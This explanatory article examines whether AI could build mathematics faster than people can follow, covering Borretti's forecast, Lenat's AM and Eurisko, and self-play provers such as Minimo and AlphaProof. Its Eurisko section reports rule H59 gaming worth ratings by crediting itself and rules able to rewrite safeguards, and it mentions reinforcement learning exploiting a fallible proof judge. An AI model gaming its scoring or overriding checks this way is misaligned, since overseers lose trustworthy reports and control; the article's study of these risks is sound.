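# Recursive self-improvement in mathematics: what happens if AI creates new fields faster than people can follow

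## The scenario, the worry about oversight, and the opposing view

Recursive self-improvement occurs when a system's output makes the system, or its successor, better at producing more output. In mathematics, the term refers to a scenario in which AI systems prove theorems, develop new concepts from them, and use those concepts to prove more theorems, until no person can learn what they have built. Some people conclude that humans could then no longer judge AI research, because AI research depends on mathematics. Others expect AI to level off near what humans collectively know.

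### Terms

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people suspect is true but nobody has proved. Once proved, it is called a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers, was a conjecture from 1859 until 20 November 2026. On that day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof written with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code long, according to Christina Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026).

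A field is a body of mathematics with its own definitions, methods and questions. For example, group theory, the study of symmetry, starts from the definition of a group (roughly, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo), and most of its questions make no sense to anyone who has not learned that definition. Theory-building means inventing definitions, concepts and questions, rather than answering existing questions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, rates theory-building at least as significant as problem solving.

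Mathematicians normally write proofs for each other and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language exact enough for a program to check. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects each step. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem without following its proof, but still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is faithful, meaning that it says what the informal theorem was meant to say. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries in February 2026, according to *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee, the expert who reads a paper for a journal, to Lean.

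In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Formal proof suits this method because Lean can score an attempt without a human marker. Nobody has an equally simple way to score a new definition.

### Borretti's scenario and its ancestors

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems. The next day the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) argued in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* that people would lose every role they might hope to keep in mathematics. Borretti expects that people will not direct the machines for long, because AI will come to have better taste in problems. AI will also be better at organising the results into a coherent body of theory. In Borretti's view, people will keep the role of student longest, until the distance from elementary mathematics to the frontier exceeds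 what anyone can learn in a lifetime, however narrow their focus.

Borretti also rejects the reply that somebody must understand the results before anyone can use them. AI systems would use the new mathematics to do science and the new science to do engineering. A firm that paused to let humans understand each step would lose to firms that did not. He thinks chess is a poor comparison for the same reason. People still play chess although computers play it far better, but nobody would gain a commercial advantage by removing the human players, because better chess does not help anyone design a drug. He adds that he wrote in definite terms for simplicity and that the whole forecast depends on AI continuing to improve as it has for about six years.

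The statistician I. J. Good made the general form of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with this passage and notes that many people have since questioned it. The mathematical scenario has more steps than Good's argument, because the machine produces theorems, which someone or something must then use to build a better machine.

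Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* in 2000, imagines life for the researchers left behind. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, it was retitled "The Evolution of Human Science" two years later. The story is written as an editorial in a journal that last received a submission of original research 25 years earlier. Science is now done by "metahumans", people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, who share their findings through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Ordinary scientists interpret this work by deciphering translated papers, taking metahuman devices apart to learn the physics inside, and observing metahuman laboratories from a distance. They make progress, and experiments confirm one group's reading of decade-old papers on genetics. Chiang's humans face no competition from the metahumans,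 whereas Borretti's forecast depends mostly on competition between firms.

### Four claims

The scenario combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

1. Machines do theory-building.
2. Each layer speeds the next, a layer being a set of results or concepts that a reader can understand only after learning an earlier set.
3. People fall behind for good.
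4. People can then no longer judge AI research.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that some systems formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. Posing questions is part of theory-building, though a conjecture phrased in existing definitions is a small part of it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a harder test, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover is given the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, without outside data or theory, and asked to decide whether it is true. In its original form, the conjecture limits the size of the coefficients obtained by multiplying out a certain infinite product, and a good undergraduate can understand it. Pierre Deligne's proof, completed in 1974, drew on a large body of algebraic geometry that mathematicians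 had spent decades building. A machine that passed would probably have had to invent something comparable, though it might instead find a short elementary argument that everyone had missed. That would be remarkable problem solving, but not evidence of theory-building.

Mathematicians already take longer to reach the frontier than they used to. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years, and found that the average age at first publication in those journals rose significantly, as did the number of references in single-author papers and the number of coauthors per paper. This change has been slow, and people have so far still been able to reach the frontier. Borretti makes the stronger claim that people will fall behind permanently, because reaching the frontier will take longer than a human lifetime.

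People could also fall behind if AI invented no new concepts and only answered existing questions in sufficient volume. Tao expects AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write them up readably, and readable papers to overwhelm the volunteer referees. Even the published results would be too many for mathematicians to work into the standard theory.

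The worry about oversight arises when this mathematics is used in AI itself. Suppose a new training method works for reasons that depend on several layers of mathematics no person has learned. A reviewer would have to approve the method without understanding why it works or when it might fail. *Post-Comprehensible AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a milder situation, in which almost no one can keep up with AI knowledge and the public comes to depend on a few insiders. Borretti's scenario has no such insiders. The worry depends on whether a person has to understand a piece of research to judge it, which is a separate question.

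The plateau view denies both that machines do theory-building and that each layer speeds the next. It holds that AI's mathematical ability levels off near what humans collectively know, because the material it works from is human. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) calls the results of that autumn an achievement, "full stop", but points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the record of earlier work on them. Borretti thinks the best argument for the plateau view is that reinforcement learning may not generalise well beyond areas, such as formal proof and coding, where a program can check the answer. He replies that a great deal of money and many clever people are working on the problem, which is a reason to expect progress but does not identify a mechanism. Even a plateau would be high, because no individual knows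 more than a sliver of what mathematicians know collectively. A system that commanded all of it could spend years finding results that specialists had missed because they lacked a method from another field.

### Three feedback loops

Discussions of self-improving mathematics tend to run together several ways in which output could feed back into ability. They have different bottlenecks.

**Proofs become training data.** A model proposes proofs, Lean discards the wrong ones, and developers train the next model on the rest. That model proves harder theorems, and the cycle repeats without anyone having to read the proofs. It is unclear how much a model learns from raw proofs. Tao observes that today's systems learned from results that mathematicians had spent a long time digesting. They restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to related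 results and make it part of the standard toolkit. Tao calls this the slowest stage of all. If models need material of that quality and only people can produce it, the cycle can go no faster than people work, but if checked, undigested proofs are nearly as useful for training, the only limit is computing speed.

**New concepts let mathematicians prove more theorems.** In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) ranks a theorem about Garside categories (an algebraic structure) as his second-best result, and calls it "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes a few pages once the right preliminaries are in place, and the achievement was developing those preliminaries.

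Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, put this effect into mathematical form, starting from place notation. With only a symbol for one, writing 9,999 takes 9,999 symbols. Adding symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand reduces this to 36, nine of each. With a new symbol for every power of ten, no number needs more than nine symbols per digit, so a few definitions exponentially extend the range a writer can cover. This depends on the order of the symbols not mattering. Aksenov and colleagues proved that for strings in which order matters, and in which no two different strings are equal, even a much larger set of abbreviations extends the range only by a fixed multiple.

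They then measured Mathlib to see which case mathematics resembles. An entry's depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of definitions leading from it down to primitive terms. Depth reaches about 300. The typical entry is roughly 50 to 120 tokens long at every depth, but its fully expanded length about doubles with each level, reaching about 10<sup>104</sup> primitive terms at the extreme. This matches the place-notation pattern and supports the loop for the kind of mathematics people have built.

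It is weaker support for whatever machines might build. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics occupies a small, unusually compressible part of all valid deductions. A machine working outside that part would get little help from its own definitions. Within it, the machine would get the speed-up, but each layer should remain short to state for a reader who knows the layers beneath it, so the difficulty for people would come from the number of layers.

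**New mathematics improves the algorithms that train AI.** This is the loop closest to Good's argument. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, and applying it to blocks within blocks gives savings that grow with the size of the matrix. If a machine found a much better method that was practical on real chips, its successors would take less computation to train. Most theorems, such as those about prime numbers, normally have no effect on training. So mathematics could advance quickly through the other two loops while this one contributed little. Borretti's essay covers the effects of the new mathematics on science and engineering but doesn't estimate how much of it would improve AI.

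### The backlog: an illustrative calculation

The backlog is the set of machine-produced results that no person has yet understood. Nobody has measured how fast machines produce results or how fast people understand them, so the numbers below are invented to show which quantities matter.

Suppose machines produce one layer a month and people absorb one layer a year. After three years, the machines have produced 36 layers and people have absorbed 3. If the machines then stopped, people would need another 33 years to catch up.

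Borretti's condition about lifetimes follows quickly from these figures. Suppose a career lasts 40 years, long enough to learn 40 layers, and every student starts from the mathematics people know today. After 40 months there are 40 new layers. A student who begins after that cannot reach even the frontier as it stood on the day they started.

Better exposition helps people absorb each layer faster, and it can merge several layers into one so that there is less to learn. In *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) compare learning a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller, and argue that good tutorials, notation and abstractions could make the climb far easier. The table assumes that teaching raises the rate at which people absorb layers to four a year, and that rewriting merges every four machine-made layers into one.

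| Case | Layers to learn after three years | Absorbed | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 36 | 3 | 33 |
| Faster learning | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Merged layers | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Faster learning and merged layers | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Machine output doubles each year, no merging, faster learning | 84 | 12 | 72 |
| Machine output doubles each year, faster learning and merged layers | 21 | 11 | 10 |

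If machine output stays constant, the two improvements together remove the backlog. If each layer speeds up the next, so that output doubles every year, people with the same improvements keep up for the first year and then fall behind. To keep up with accelerating output, exposition would have to keep improving too.

Olah and Carter warn that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so people who have yet to absorb a layer can't explain it to others, though machines might be able to. Borretti predicts that AI will teach better than humans do. He apparently doesn't notice that this counts against his own conclusion, since better teaching helps people learn faster. Tao finds the record mixed so far. AI-written proofs often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the new idea, and a very polished text can hide the signs of difficulty that help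 a reader see where to slow down.

Adding readers reduces the backlog's breadth, the number of separate results waiting to be understood, but does little for its depth, the number of layers one reader must learn in sequence. If 36 results are independent and each takes a year to understand, 36 people can cover them in a year by taking one each. If each result builds on the one before, a person who wants to understand the last one needs 36 years, and colleagues can shorten that only by writing better explanations. Mathematicians already divide up breadth. A speaker in a Live Science article on AI-generated proofs mentions a paper with 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part.

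How deep mathematics already is depends on what one counts. Aksenov and colleagues measured 300 levels in Mathlib, while Li and colleagues, who extracted the dependencies differently, found a longest chain of 84 entries. Neither figure measures how many steps a student would have to learn in sequence, because Lean automatically inserts 74.2 per cent of the links in Li and colleagues' network. Many of these links record facts that no student would count as a step, such as that a whole number is also a real number.

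A reader can also reduce how much they need to learn by taking proofs on trust. Li and colleagues found that 43.9 per cent of the links in Mathlib come only from proofs and 8.1 per cent only from statements, so someone who only wants to know what is true, and relies on the kernel to check the proofs, can ignore a large share of the material a theorem depends on. Definitions are harder to skip, because a reader who has not learned the terms in a theorem's statement cannot tell what the kernel has accepted.

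## AM and Eurisko: programs that invented concepts and then stalled

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts and then worked on them. AM is an early test of two of the four claims, that machines build theories and that each layer speeds the next. It doesn't test whether people fall behind or lose the ability to judge research, because Lenat could follow everything AM produced. Lenat reported in his thesis, *AM* (1976), that the program started from elementary facts about sets, reached the prime numbers, and did worse the further it moved from its starting point. He then spent years on a second program, Eurisko, to remove the cause of this decline.

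### Concepts, rules and the agenda

AM stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with about 25 named slots. The frame for prime numbers had slots for definitions, examples (2, 3, 5, 7), near misses (0 and 1), broader and narrower concepts, conjectures, and a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. Most slots started out empty. AM began with 115 frames for ideas such as set, list, equality and union. Lenat wanted it to start with roughly the concepts a four-year-old has, so he left out numbers and proof.

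Lenat wrote about 250 rules of thumb by hand for what AM should do with the frames. Some rules fill in slots, for instance by looking for examples of a concept among the examples of a broader one. Other rules create concepts. If some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, AM defines a new concept for the things that are both. A rule can also propose further work, such as trying to generalise X when AM finds very few examples of it.

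AM kept proposed tasks on a list called the agenda. Each task came with reasons, and each reason had a numerical rating. To get a task's priority, AM squared the ratings, added them, took the square root and scaled the result. It then multiplied this by a weighted sum of three worths: 0.2 times that of the type of action, 0.3 times that of the slot and 0.5 times that of the concept. AM ran the highest-priority task for a time that depended on its priority, then took the next one. It had no theorem to aim for. A typical run went through about 200 tasks in an hour of processor time.

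### From equality to Goldbach's conjecture

AM reached numbers by starting from equality. It looked for pairs of equal structures and found hardly any, which triggered its rule about generalising rare concepts. One generalisation ignored what the elements were and compared only how many there were. AM then made a standard representative for each size, a collection of identical marks, and Lenat renamed these "numbers". Merging two collections gave addition. AM arrived at multiplication in four separate ways, and rated it more highly because they agreed.

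Reversing multiplication gave the ways of factoring a number, and from there AM defined the divisors of a number. The thesis prints what followed, task by task:

1. AM listed divisors for 26 numbers. The divisors of 6, for example, are 1, 2, 3 and 6.
2. A rule recommended extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. No number had none, and only the number 1 had one. It found 24 numbers with exactly two and created a concept for them. It also found 11 with exactly three, and all of those were perfect squares.
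3. AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors. Every root had exactly two divisors: 49 has the divisors 1, 7 and 49, and its root 7 has 1 and 7. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the interest rating of two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. Lenat typed in a name for them, "primes".
4. AM compared the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12 they are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. It conjectured that one of the products always consists only of primes, and then that there is never more than one such product. Together these make up the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes.
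5. By analogy, AM examined the ways of writing a number as a sum. Pairs of primes often appeared, as in 10 = 3 + 7, so it isolated the numbers that have such a pair. Apart from 0 and 2, every even number it had examined was among them.

The last observation is Goldbach's conjecture from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. AM could only propose this and unique factorisation, because it could not prove anything.

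AM also printed a warning that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless". The warning came from one of Lenat's rules rather than from mathematical taste. Whenever AM formed a concept from the extreme cases of an operation, the rule added a note that conjectures linking the two would probably be useful. AM derived primes from divisors, so the note applied to conjectures about primes and multiplication but not to Goldbach's, which is about adding primes. Lenat agreed that the conjecture was useless, but number theorists have good reason to disagree, because attempts to prove it helped produce the sieve methods they still use.

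### How much the measure of interest mattered

AM ended a run with about 300 concepts, of which about 200 were new. Lenat judged about 130 of the new ones acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might reasonably have looked at them. He considered about two dozen of those significant. He called the other 60 or 70 new concepts "real losers", including the set of even primes, which has one member. At one stage AM kept composing the operation "compose" with itself until Lenat added a rule against such repetition.

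Nearly all of AM's good concepts were already known to mathematicians. The best candidate for a new one was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat hadn't seen it before and worked out a small theory of it by hand, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. On the first claim, then, AM did a modest form of theory-building, because it defined concepts that nobody had given it and chose some of them for further study.

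How far did those choices depend on the numbers Lenat had put in? He altered AM in several ways to find out.

| Change to AM | Effect |
|---|---|
| Give all 115 starting concepts the same worth | Much the same major discoveries, about three times slower |
| Run a random task from the top 20 | About three times slower, with topics dropped midway |
| Rank tasks only by how many reasons they have | Whole classes of tasks never ran |
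| Equal starting worths, no task ever discarded, and a random choice from the whole agenda | At least a hundred times slower |
| Remove the concept of equality | AM never found numbers |

The starting worths needed little tuning, and AM mostly corrected bad ones as it ran. It relied much more on the reasons, which came from the rules. AM's measure of interest was therefore Lenat's judgement about what makes a concept promising, expressed in about 250 rules. He based many of them on how mathematicians work and called them "compiled hindsight".

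### Why AM stalled

Lenat counted AM's progress in levels, which correspond closely to layers. Numbers and arithmetic were one level above sets, and primes and divisibility were another level up. AM got little further. It defined exponentiation but dropped it after finding no obvious properties of it. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which it would have needed for any further number theory, and it did not come close to fractions.

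AM ran out of memory at the end of each run, but Lenat thought its rules were the real limit. They suited sets and simple operations on sets. Once AM had defined primes, it needed rules about primes and had no effective way to produce them. A test in plane geometry fits this explanation. Lenat added a couple of dozen geometric concepts but no new rules, and AM rediscovered congruent and similar triangles. The rules were general enough to start AM off in a second subject, but there too it advanced only one level beyond its starting concepts.

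Lenat later thought that AM's early success needed explaining as well. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and Brown traced much of it to Lisp, the programming language he had used to write AM. He had already set out the argument in detail in *EURISKO* (1983). AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave AM a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many simple mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, so small changes to one useful definition often produced another. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

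The same argument gives a second reason for the stall. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to a program that long seldom produce anything useful. Aksenov and colleagues found the opposite in Mathlib, where an entry stays about the same length however many layers it builds on. AM's new concepts didn't keep later definitions short, so each level made the next one harder to reach, which is evidence against the second claim.

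Lenat also discounted AM's rediscovery of arithmetic. He had supplied the concept of a bag, a collection in which order doesn't matter but repeats count, and a bag of identical marks is very nearly a whole number.

Other researchers objected that the published account did not make clear what had produced AM's results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" and used the program to illustrate a wider complaint, that AI researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. Lenat's thesis gives them some support. He could not measure what each rule contributed because he had combined many of them in the code, and he also tidied the wording of the sample output.

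Lenat's account of AM's best run is also inconsistent. He wrote that AM received no help from the user, but his own task list shows the user giving it procedures for square roots, factorisations and divisors. AM already had definitions of all three concepts and needed faster ways to compute them. The user's procedures supplied some of the examples from which AM drew its conjectures.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote on the AI Digest mailing list that AM's behaviour was a success but that AM was a "methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

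### Eurisko: rules that rewrite rules

If AM stalled because it had no new rules, the obvious remedy was to have the program invent rules as well as concepts. Eurisko represented each rule as a concept with slots, so a rule could examine, copy and alter other rules just as it altered sets or numbers. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in AM, because a better rule could help produce further rules.

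Lenat's first attempts went badly because a rule's condition or action could fill more than a page of Lisp, and random changes nearly always ruined it. He spent several years breaking rules into smaller pieces, with a separate slot for each kind of test or action. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and altered rules were then often valid.

In one episode, Eurisko applied a rule for generalising any operation that had succeeded many times. It used this on another rule with such a record, replacing an "and" in that rule's condition with an "or". The new version's condition was met far more often, but the rule was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. The one it kept unchanged prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's condition.

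Eurisko found little in mathematics. It started with AM's set theory and 50 rules that covered most of what AM's rules had done, and later worked on number theory too. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand further concepts and found 200 interesting, of which 11 were useful new rules. One was that anyone who needs the inverse of a function even once should first look for a fast way to compute it. But Lenat conceded that Eurisko had found no powerful new rules specific to sets or numbers. He suggested that mathematicians had already exhausted these subjects, or that he had represented them too rigidly. The first suggestion might explain why Eurisko found no rules that were new to mathematicians, but not why it failed to rediscover more of the rules they already use.

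Eurisko did much better at a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under long, intricate rules. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and loaded with small weapons. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's new rules every 12 hours of running time, discarding bad ones and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent. A simulated battle could show which of two designs was better, but no comparable test existed for two definitions in number theory, so in mathematics Eurisko still depended on worth ratings that its own rules assigned.

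Those ratings were open to abuse. One of the first rules Eurisko created, H59, soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that whenever a conjecture received a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. In the end he moved a small part of the code to where the rules couldn't change it.

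### Why the stall says little about learned systems

AM's rules stayed the same while its concepts changed, and Lenat blamed the stall on that mismatch. Learned systems that pose their own problems do not start with this defect, though they may have others, because training also changes how they choose what to try next. AM also ran for about an hour at a time on a machine with 256,000 words of memory, and could not check whether its conjectures were true. A present-day system has far more computing power and can check its proofs in Lean.

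AM is also weak evidence for the plateau view. It stopped at elementary number theory, well short of what an undergraduate learns, so it cannot have run out of human mathematics to draw on.

The difficulty of scoring concepts is more likely to carry over, because Lean does not remove it. Developers who train a system to produce interesting concepts still have to choose a measure of interest, and the system may find a way to score well on it without producing anything interesting, as H59 did.

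## Provers that train on problems they set themselves

Unlike AM, which could neither prove its conjectures nor learn from them, newer systems do both. A language model writes mathematical statements, a prover (often the same model) tries to prove them, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The language model and the prover then train on the results. These systems are the clearest examples of proofs becoming training data. They learn to find proofs, but researchers who want them to build theories still need a way to score definitions.

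### Propose, prove, check, retrain

In the simplest version, the model works through a fixed list of problems instead of proposing its own. Researchers call this expert iteration, and *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) describes it as repeatedly training a model on its own earlier attempts.

*Goedel-Prover* (2025) describes one such system. An existing prover attempted 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million formal statements. Lean checked them, and the developers kept one valid proof for every statement that had any. They trained a base model on this collection, had the new model attempt the statements again, and added its successes to the collection for the next round. The attempts took six hours on 64 graphics processors, while one pass of training took about 12 hours on four. Searching for proofs therefore used about eight times as much computing as one pass of training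 on them.

Lean's verdict on each attempt serves as the label, so nobody has to mark the attempts. Developers can also use a language model as the judge, which lets the prover write ordinary prose. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on two olympiads with the help of a trained judge. But such a judge sometimes accepts a false proof, and according to a summary of *MaxProof*, reinforcement learning readily exploits these mistakes. With Lean, a prover could get a false proof accepted only by finding a flaw in the checker itself.

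Expert iteration slows down when the list runs out of problems of suitable difficulty. A prover that makes 16 attempts at each problem, with a one in ten chance of success per attempt, will find at least one proof about 81 per cent of the time. If the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, that falls to about 0.16 per cent, and nearly all the computing produces no proofs to learn from. Very easy problems are little better, since the prover learns almost nothing from a proof it would have written anyway.

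*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that trains on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture. It would stop improving once it could prove the 100 theorems, because no small change to the prover would visibly change its performance on Goldbach. To keep improving, it would need new problems harder than the theorems but easier than Goldbach, and only slightly beyond its current ability. As the prover improves, the right level of difficulty rises, so the part that proposes problems has to keep learning too.

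### Minimo: starting from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that uses no human proofs or theorems. It starts with the axioms of a subject, which are the basic statements it may assume, and a language model with random initial settings. Such a model would normally write gibberish, so Minimo restricts each next symbol to those that can continue a well-formed statement. Even the untrained model therefore writes grammatical conjectures, though many of them are false.

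Minimo then searches for a proof step by step, using the same model to judge which steps look promising. At first it proves only 10 to 20 per cent of its conjectures. It learns from failed attempts by keeping any true statements it derived along the way. While failing to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, for example, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which it records as a conjecture with a proof. When Poesia and colleagues turned this feature off, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

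Minimo measures a conjecture's difficulty by how unlikely the current model was to produce the proof that it found. It labels the least likely 10 per cent of proofs "hard" and the most likely half "trivial", and the model learns to write conjectures that match a requested label. Because the labels depend on the latest batch, a conjecture has to be harder in later rounds to count as "hard".

Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo, a prover that poses its own conjectures, for five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three subjects. The proofs of its conjectures became longer in all three.

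| Subject | Average steps, first and last round | Longest proof, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67, then 5 | 4, then 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75, then 4.21 | 5, then 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36, then 3.35 | 4, then 7 |

Minimo also got better at problems written by people, which it had not trained on. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial for Lean. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires choosing the right variable for induction.

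But the prover's gains shrank in the last rounds. Minimo also proves everything directly from the axioms. It can't cite an earlier theorem or introduce a definition, so its conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, its early conjectures included e = e, where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged. The conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if e = (g<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, then e<sup>2</sup> = e(e(e((g<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>2</sup>))). Minimo needed nine steps to prove this, but a student would see at once that both sides equal e.

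### The Self-play Theorem Prover: variations on known theorems

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) started from existing mathematics instead. Their Self-play Theorem Prover uses one language model as both conjecturer and prover. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), the conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma (a helper result) from that proof, and writes a related statement. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that the current prover could barely prove, while the prover trains by expert iteration.

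During training the system generated 51.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems, compared with 13.1 per cent for the best earlier system trained by expert iteration. This is good evidence that posing new problems helps a prover keep improving after a fixed list stops being useful, although other differences between the systems may explain some of the gap.

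The conjecturer tends to concentrate on a few topics, even when it starts from varied theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) identifies two weaknesses of the method: this narrowing, and unstable training caused by constantly changing problems. Dong and Ma's reward favours conjectures that are difficult but provable, so a conjecturer can score well by producing many variations of one difficult inequality.

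*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* models theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones, and a simplified conjecturer as a random walk along those links. It proves that, under certain conditions, the prover keeps proving more theorems each round. One condition is that the walk connects the network well enough, which a conjecturer that stays in one small part of the network would probably violate. The network is fixed, so the result does not cover a system that invents concepts and thereby creates theorems nobody could state before.

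### AlphaProof: 80 million problems and a training course for each hard one

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that used far more computing power. It was modelled on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Chess games all start from the same position, but a prover needs many different statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem.

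Some of the translations were unfaithful, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof also helped improve the translator. Where an expert had already translated a problem, a weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the machine's translation was equivalent to the expert's. Successful translations joined the translator's training examples, which grew from about 7,000 to about 70,000.

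AlphaProof first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, and then from its own attempts. It lost one point for every step in a proof, so shorter proofs scored higher. A scheduler gave priority to problems it rated as "interesting", meaning only that they were new or that AlphaProof had recently solved them on some attempts and failed on others. Learning from its own attempts took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and translation took about another 100,000.

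In this phase nearly all of the problems ultimately came from people. When AlphaProof cannot solve a problem, its system generates new ones to train on. Gemini writes variants of the original problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and then writes variants of the most promising ones. After up to 15 rounds, there are hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem, and stops when it has proved the original.

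| Computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | International Mathematical Olympiad | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof attempted five of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after experts had translated them by hand. It solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Each solution needed two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

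Training on variants lets AlphaProof improve on a particular problem, but what it learns doesn't help with later problems because each specialist copy starts from the same general model. The returns also diminish on olympiad problems, where increasing the computing from 50 to 500 TPU-days raised the share solved by only 4.4 percentage points.

### Provers in 2026

These scores are now out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) reports that general language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, and that a few months later several AI systems could solve nearly all the problems in Putnam-level sets. In May 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that many of the advances came from general models without special mathematical training. Castelvecchi put the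 longest proofs they could write at three or four pages, though models that Google was testing internally could already do better. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude, which Alpöge published in November 2026, is far longer.

*Eureka* (2026) distinguishes specially trained provers from systems that give a general model Lean as a tool. Eureka, a public proving service, is the second kind, and its open model has had no extra training for the task. The success of general models is weak evidence of how far a prover can get by training on problems it sets itself, because general models train on so much else.

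Specialised provers have also improved. The Self-play Theorem Prover scored 65.0 per cent on miniF2F with 3,200 attempts per problem. FriendliAI's *OProver 8B* reports that the larger OProver model scored 93.3 per cent with 32 attempts. After each round of training, the developers add OProver's verified proofs to a collection that it can search while working on new problems. When they removed Lean's error messages, the larger model's scores fell by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, and removing the search as well lowered them by only another 0.5 to 1.7 points. OProver can still learn from the stored proofs in training, but searching them afterwards adds little to its scores.

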